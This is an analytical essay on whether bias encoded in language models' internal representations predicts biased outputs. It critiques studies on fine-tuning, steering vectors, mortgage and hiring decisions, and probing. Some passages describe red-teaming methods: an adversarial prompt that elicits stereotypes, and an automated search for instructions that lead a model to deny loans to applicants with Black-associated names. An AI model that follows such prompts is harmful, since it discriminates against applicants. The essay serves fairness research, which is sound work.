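The phrase "encodes the bias" can mean three things. Association means that the vectors link two concepts even when the text does not, as when the vector for "nurse" in a gender-neutral sentence is closer to "woman" than the vector for "electrician" is. Extractability means that a probe can easily learn a property, such as the gender of the person in a biography, from the vectors. Causal use means that changing that information in the vectors would change the model's output.

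Association, extractability and causal use need not occur together in a model. A translation system must track whether a surgeon is "she" or "he", so gender is extractable from its vectors, but it need not link surgeons with men. It could also contain that link without using it in a particular translation. The argument works only if all its steps are about the same property, but much of the evidence for the first step is about association or extractability, while the second step needs causal use.

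### Fair outputs from a biased representation

Most earlier comparisons measured intrinsic and extrinsic bias on different texts, which could by itself explain their weak correlations. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, used the same prompts for both. The prompts were neutral openings such as "My friend is a nurse". They covered 14 professions, 16 sports and four control topics, such as diseases, with six ways of referring to the person. Three language models, including Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, continued each prompt ten times, which gave 60 continuations per profession. A larger model then labelled each continuation female, male or neutral. With F, M and N for the three counts, the expressed bias of a profession e is

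bias(e) = (F − M) / (F + M + N)

and the polarization of all the professions is

mean of |bias(e) − μ| / (1 + |μ|)

where μ is the average of their bias scores. A model that writes "he" about everyone has a polarization of zero, because it treats all professions alike.

Encoded bias was measured by taking the model's vector at the end of each prompt and calculating how far it points along a gender direction, estimated from pairs such as "woman" and "man". The more these values differ between professions, the stronger the encoded bias. Since the prompts do not mention gender, the differences measure how the model associates professions with gender.

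They then fine-tuned the models on more than 12,000 examples to reduce gender bias. Llama's score for "electrician" went from −0.90 to −0.17. The encoded differences between professions shrank too, but stayed larger than the differences along almost all of 200 random directions. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the contrast, since fine-tuning reduced both kinds of bias, though it reduced the expressed kind much more.

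The new outputs may also have been unfair. Fine-tuning made the continuations more neutral, and neutral continuations pull the score towards zero. If 10 of the 60 continuations about an electrician were male and the other 50 neutral, the score would be −0.17 even though every gendered continuation was male. The correlation between encoded and expressed scores also stayed high for professions, so the fine-tuned model still tended to rank professions in the same stereotyped order. Examining the outputs more closely would have revealed this bias without the vectors.

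*Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, by the Bank of England researchers Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), provides much better evidence of equal outputs. They tested Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, with one name typical of White Americans and the other of Black Americans. The model approved 27.27% of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13% of those with Black-associated names. Its decisions differed in only 22 pairs, with 12 favoring the White-associated name and 10 the Black-associated name. The 95% confidence interval for the gap therefore runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. The model's confidence in its decisions hardly differed either.

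The average difference between the paired vectors grew from a length of almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced much smaller differences, so the model does distinguish the two groups of names. But even at its peak, the difference is only about 1% of the vectors' length. It is also closer to extractability than to association, because it doesn't show that the model links either group with unpaid loans.

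Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, measured something closer to a harmful association. They averaged a model's vectors for statements by experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and subtracted the average for statements by novices to get an expertise direction. They then gave three models questions from 20 professions, adding a remark such as "For reference, I'm a woman", and measured how far each model's vector for the prompt pointed in that direction. They also measured the reading level of each answer, assuming that a model writes more complex text for someone it represents as an expert.

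Reading level hardly varied with the user's race or gender, but it did vary with income. The internal score varied more. Gemma-2-2B gave White and Black users higher expertise scores than Hispanic and Asian users, while the larger Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. These patterns conflict, and the second reverses a familiar stereotype, so the score may partly reflect something other than perceived competence. It is also unclear whether the differences are real, because the text describes differences between racial groups, but according to the caption of the chart that shows them, there were no significant differences by gender or race.

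Another study uses a probe that cannot support its conclusion. Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, asked five models ambiguous questions to which the correct answer is always "unknown". Telling Llama3-8B to reason step by step raised its share of correct answers on one benchmark from 43% to 76%. Probes could still predict from the hidden states whether a model would pick the stereotypical, the anti-stereotypical or the "unknown" answer, and Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remains embedded there. But a model's hidden states have to contain information about the answer it will give, whether or not that answer is biased.

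A critic could accept all these results and still reject the first step, because encoding gender is not the same as stereotyping. A model that has learned that most nurses are women has learned something true, and it needs information about gender for tasks such as working out whom "she" refers to. A defender of the first step can reply that true information can still lead to unfair treatment of individuals, as when a classifier fails to identify a woman as a surgeon because most surgeons are men. But this reply is about how the model uses the information rather than whether the model encodes it.

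### From encoded bias to behavior

Bouchouchi and colleagues' best evidence for the second step comes from changing the task. Fine-tuning cut Llama's polarization from 0.28 to 0.08 when the model wrote short texts for English learners, but it did not reduce the bias when the model wrote bedtime stories about the same professions. The prompts did not ask for stereotypes, so a developer could realistically miss this bias.

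They also used an adversarial prompt to ask the fine-tuned model for stereotyped descriptions. Polarization in the original test rose to 0.39, close to the 0.44 measured before fine-tuning. This is weaker evidence, because a model can describe stereotypes on request without otherwise relying on them.

To test for causal use, Bouchouchi and colleagues removed the part of every vector that lay along the gender direction. Writing h for the model's vector and v for the gender direction, with length one, the new vector is

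h′ = h − (h · v)v

Removing the difference between "woman" and "man" at every layer lowered polarization from 0.44 to 0.08 in the original model, and from 0.39 to 0.11 in the fine-tuned model with the adversarial prompt. This direction clearly matters for gendered writing. However, removing it may just make it harder for the model to write "she" or "he" where it otherwise would. That alone would lower polarization, whether or not the link between professions and gender lay in the same direction.

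Tripathy and Buckmann did the opposite and added information. They took the average difference μ between the vectors for Black- and White-associated names and added a multiple of it to the vector for an application:

h′ = h + αμ

One experiment used steering, which moved the representations of 32 approved applications with White-associated names towards the average for Black-associated names. With α at 40, steering in the middle layers turned almost all the approvals into denials. Steering applications with Black-associated names in the opposite direction had much less effect.

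The most serious problem with this result is that such vectors might never arise in normal use. At a layer in the middle of the network, μ is about 1% of the size of the application's own vector, so adding 40 times μ changes the vector by about 40% of its size. Changing the name on a real application moves the vector by only about μ on average. Tripathy and Buckmann had already tested changes of that smaller size in their 1,500 pairs and found no measurable difference in approvals.

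They offer two replies. The first is a placebo test, in which steering with the average difference between names from the same racial group flipped far fewer decisions. But the placebo vectors were also much shorter, so the same α gave a smaller push. The second is that differences taken from the late layers, where they are largest, worked even better when added in the middle. With the vector from layer 46, an α of 10 was enough to flip every approval. But the late vectors are much longer, so a smaller α does not mean a smaller push. Random vectors of the same length would be a fairer control for both tests.

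Results from other models add to the doubt. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering was most effective on applications with Black-associated names, the reverse of the pattern in Gemma. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the combined probability of the two permitted answers, approve and deny, fell below one half at the layers where steering had an effect, so the intervention had disrupted the model so badly that its decisions were no longer very meaningful.

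Tripathy and Buckmann also showed that the bias can appear without steering. They used a second language model to search for instructions that would lower Gemma's approval rate for Black-associated names without mentioning race. With the best instructions from four searches, Gemma had the following approval rates on 500 new pairs of applications.

| Search | White-associated names | Black-associated names |
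|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.6% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 24.4% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 15.6% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 19.6% | 17.8% |

This is better evidence than steering because the vectors come from text that someone could give the model. The two largest gaps came from instructions that told the model to take names into account, which comes close to asking for discrimination. The instructions from the third search halved the approval rate for Black-associated names relative to White-associated ones without telling the model to do this.

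In a further experiment, training just 5,888 of the model's 12 billion parameters quickly taught it to deny applications with Black-associated names. This shows how easily a model can use the difference between the names, but not that it had a latent bias, since training could also teach it to discriminate by the first letter of a surname.

Fuentes and Mueller's hiring experiment tests a longer chain, from a candidate's name to the model's internal expertise score to the hiring decision. They gave three models 111 résumés for an IT job and steered the models along the expertise direction.

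| Model | Hired, steered towards novice | Hired, no steering | Hired, steered towards expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

Steering shows that the direction can influence hiring, but the differences between groups are much smaller and may be too small to affect it. Hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or gender, though an experiment with so few résumés could have missed a moderate difference. In Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that the model relies more on qualities such as adaptability and teamwork. If so, a difference in expertise scores would be a poor predictor of who gets the job.

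### Bias that carries over from one prompt to another

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) provides a different kind of evidence for the second step. It uses WinoBias, the test in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by occupation. For each of 40 occupations, the paper calculates how much more often a model chooses it when the pronoun is male than when it is female. It calculates this first from the probabilities the model gives to the two occupations as the next words, without instructions, and then from the model's answers to multiple-choice questions.

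The two sets of scores correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models they tested. When they varied the worked examples in the prompt for Llama 3 8B, the correlation never fell below 0.90. (One row of their results gives Mistral exactly the same eight figures for multiple-choice questions without examples as Llama 3 8B, which is probably a copying error.)

The amount of bias can change even when the correlation is this high. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between male and female pronouns more than halved, from 22.0 to 9.9 percentage points, when the researchers switched to multiple-choice questions, although the occupations kept roughly the same order.

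Sivakumar and colleagues call the first set of scores intrinsic bias. But Orgad and colleagues define an intrinsic measure as one that uses the encoder's vectors, and these scores use next-word probabilities, which are outputs. The study therefore shows that a model's biases in one format are a good guide to its biases in another. This supports the claim that bias persists when the prompt changes, but it also suggests that a good output test can find such bias.

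They make no claim about cause. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, come closer to a causal claim because they changed the model before adapting it to a task. They trained three language models until "women" and "men" were about equally likely answers to questions such as who has trouble repaying loans. They then fine-tuned the models as classifiers on three datasets about income, employment and credit, and compared them with classifiers built on the original models.

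Fairness improved in 23 of 27 comparisons, so reducing a model's stereotypes first can help, but most of the improvements were small. In Llama, the initial training cut the gap between the two answers from 0.560 to 0.059. When the same model predicted who earns more than $50,000, the gap between women and men in the share of positive predictions fell only from 0.308 to 0.303. On the credit data, that gap grew from 0.050 to 0.118. Fine-tuning on biased data seems to have influenced these results far more than the model's initial stereotypes did.

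### Can an intrinsic measure find the bias?

The third step needs a measure that works in practice, and a biased representation can exist without one. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, tested whether an internal gender score could identify the occupations for which a model is biased. They took biographies from Bias in Bios with the names and pronouns removed, inserted each of 470 first names, and asked four language models for the person's occupation.

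For each occupation, they correlated the share of women among people with a given name with how often the model got the occupation right. In Llama-3.1-8B, this correlation was 0.68 for dietitians and −0.55 for pastors, so the model recognized dietitians more often when they had women's names and pastors more often when they had men's. They then calculated a version of this correlation from the model's internals, using the rank correlation between how far the name's vector points in the female direction and the probability the model gives to the correct occupation.

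Across the 28 occupations, the internal and external scores correlated at 0.61 in Llama and 0.76 in Mistral-7B. The internal score missed bias for nurses and journalists and falsely indicated it for physicians and accountants. It also had an advantage over a purely intrinsic measure, because it uses the probabilities that the model assigns to occupations. A developer who already has those probabilities can measure the bias directly.

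Another problem is that probes for extractability can disagree with bias benchmarks. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar used compression to test four debiasing methods on BERT and RoBERTa, and concluded that debiasing sometimes increases encoded gender information. One of the methods, dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, improved the smaller BERT's scores on three gender-bias benchmarks, but compression in the last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63.

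This increase is tiny in bits, with the code for 1,000 gender labels shortening from about 43 bits to 41. In the larger BERT, adding gender-swapped copies of the data from the start of training lengthened the code from 43 bits to 83, but doing the same to a finished model lengthened it only to 49. It is fairer to say that most of the methods left gender about as easy to extract as before.

The methods may still have worked. They were designed to change associations, and a probe for a person's gender is a poor test of whether those associations changed.

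Zakizadeh and Pilehvar also found that fine-tuning BERT and RoBERTa to predict occupations greatly reduced compression, often to below the level of a network with random weights. They suggest that much of the bias in such classifiers may come from the head. Bias from the head cannot be detected by measuring the encoder, because such measures leave the head out. Two classifiers with a shared encoder get the same intrinsic score for the same reason.

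Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026), in *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, compared embeddings with outputs for seven categories of stereotypes about women. The correlation was 0.55 for the chat version of Llama 2 (p = 0.0008) and 0.39 for BERT (p = 0.054). Results for the base version of Llama 2 were inconsistent. They conclude that instruction tuning is associated with a closer match between a model's embeddings and its outputs.

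The results are weak evidence of a difference between the models. The p-values imply about 34 observations for the chat model and 25 for BERT, and with samples that small, correlations of 0.55 and 0.39 are not significantly different (p is about 0.46). The researchers also measured outputs differently, having BERT fill in missing words and the Llama models complete stories. Even the higher correlation leaves 70% of the variation in outputs unexplained.

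The best evidence for the third step is Bouchouchi and colleagues' finding that encoded and expressed bias correlate strongly when both are measured from the same prompts. The correlation was high for professions and close to zero for control topics such as diseases, as it should be if the measure captures gender associations. But this result compares professions within one model. A developer could use it to identify which professions to worry about, but not to decide which of two models is fairer. CEAT and similar measures gave inconsistent results when used to compare models.

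### Why not just test more outputs?

The conclusion that output tests are not enough can mean that passing one output test does not show that a model is fair. The first two steps are enough to support this, and the bedtime stories are a clear example. The conclusion can also mean that developers should measure the representation too, but then they need a reason to do that rather than run more output tests.

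The opposing position starts from the fact that a model harms people through what it does, such as denying them a job or a loan, and not through the angle between two vectors. If a model might behave differently with another task or prompt, the obvious response is to test it with that one. In nearly all the studies above, the convincing evidence of harm was an output, such as a story, a denied mortgage or a wrong occupation.

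Bouchouchi and colleagues' results show why the internal score is no substitute for measuring outputs. After fine-tuning, encoded bias stayed well above the random level for both the texts for English learners and the bedtime stories. Yet fine-tuning had removed most of the expressed bias from the learner texts and none from the stories, a difference that was visible only in the outputs.

There are good reasons to measure the representation instead of testing outputs, but they apply to particular situations. A company that publishes an encoder for others to build on cannot test classifiers that don't exist yet. A search system may rank résumés by how similar their vectors are to a job description's vector, so a biased association can directly change who appears at the top. Output tests also need someone to think of the right task, while measuring the representation might reveal a problem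 nobody had considered. So far, though, researchers have mostly looked for well-known stereotypes about gender and race, which they could also have tested for in outputs.

Some tasks need gender information, but this is a much stronger objection to removing the information than to measuring it. Tripathy and Buckmann acknowledge that demographic information may have legitimate uses and that erasing it could make a model worse. A medical model that could not represent a patient's sex would be dangerous. Developers of general-purpose models should therefore not treat low extractability as a goal in itself, although it may be a reasonable goal for a model that only screens job applications.

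### Matching the measure to the decision

Association, extractability and causal use are relevant to different decisions.

| Target | How to measure it | Decisions it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | CEAT, or a gender direction applied to neutral prompts | Which occupations and groups to include in output tests; whether to check a search system that ranks texts by their vectors | Whether the association affects a decision |
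| Extractability | A probe, scored by compression | Whether to release an encoder for others to retrain; whether deleting names and pronouns has hidden gender | Whether a head will use the information |
| Causal use | Removing or changing the information and comparing the effect with that of random changes of the same size | Whether a fix removed the model's reliance on gender or only hid it; which part of the model to repair | Whether the result holds for other tasks and prompts |

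A bank that wants to assess mortgages using one model with one fixed prompt would learn most from paired applications like Tripathy and Buckmann's, preferably with its own data. If its staff can change the prompt, the bank should repeat the test with the kinds of changes they are likely to make. Compression is a useful first check for a company that releases an encoder, but training several new heads and measuring their errors gives a more direct answer. A developer whose classifier became biased again after retraining has the best reason to study causal use, which could show whether the fault lies in the encoder or the new training data.

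Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require AI vendors to show that steering with demographic differences does not systematically change decisions. This seems premature because a large enough push in almost any direction will change what a model does, so a vendor's result would depend on the steering strength α. A workable rule would have to limit α to changes that real applications can produce and compare the effect with that of random vectors of the same length. Gemma might well pass such a test, even though some prompts from the automated search made it discriminate.
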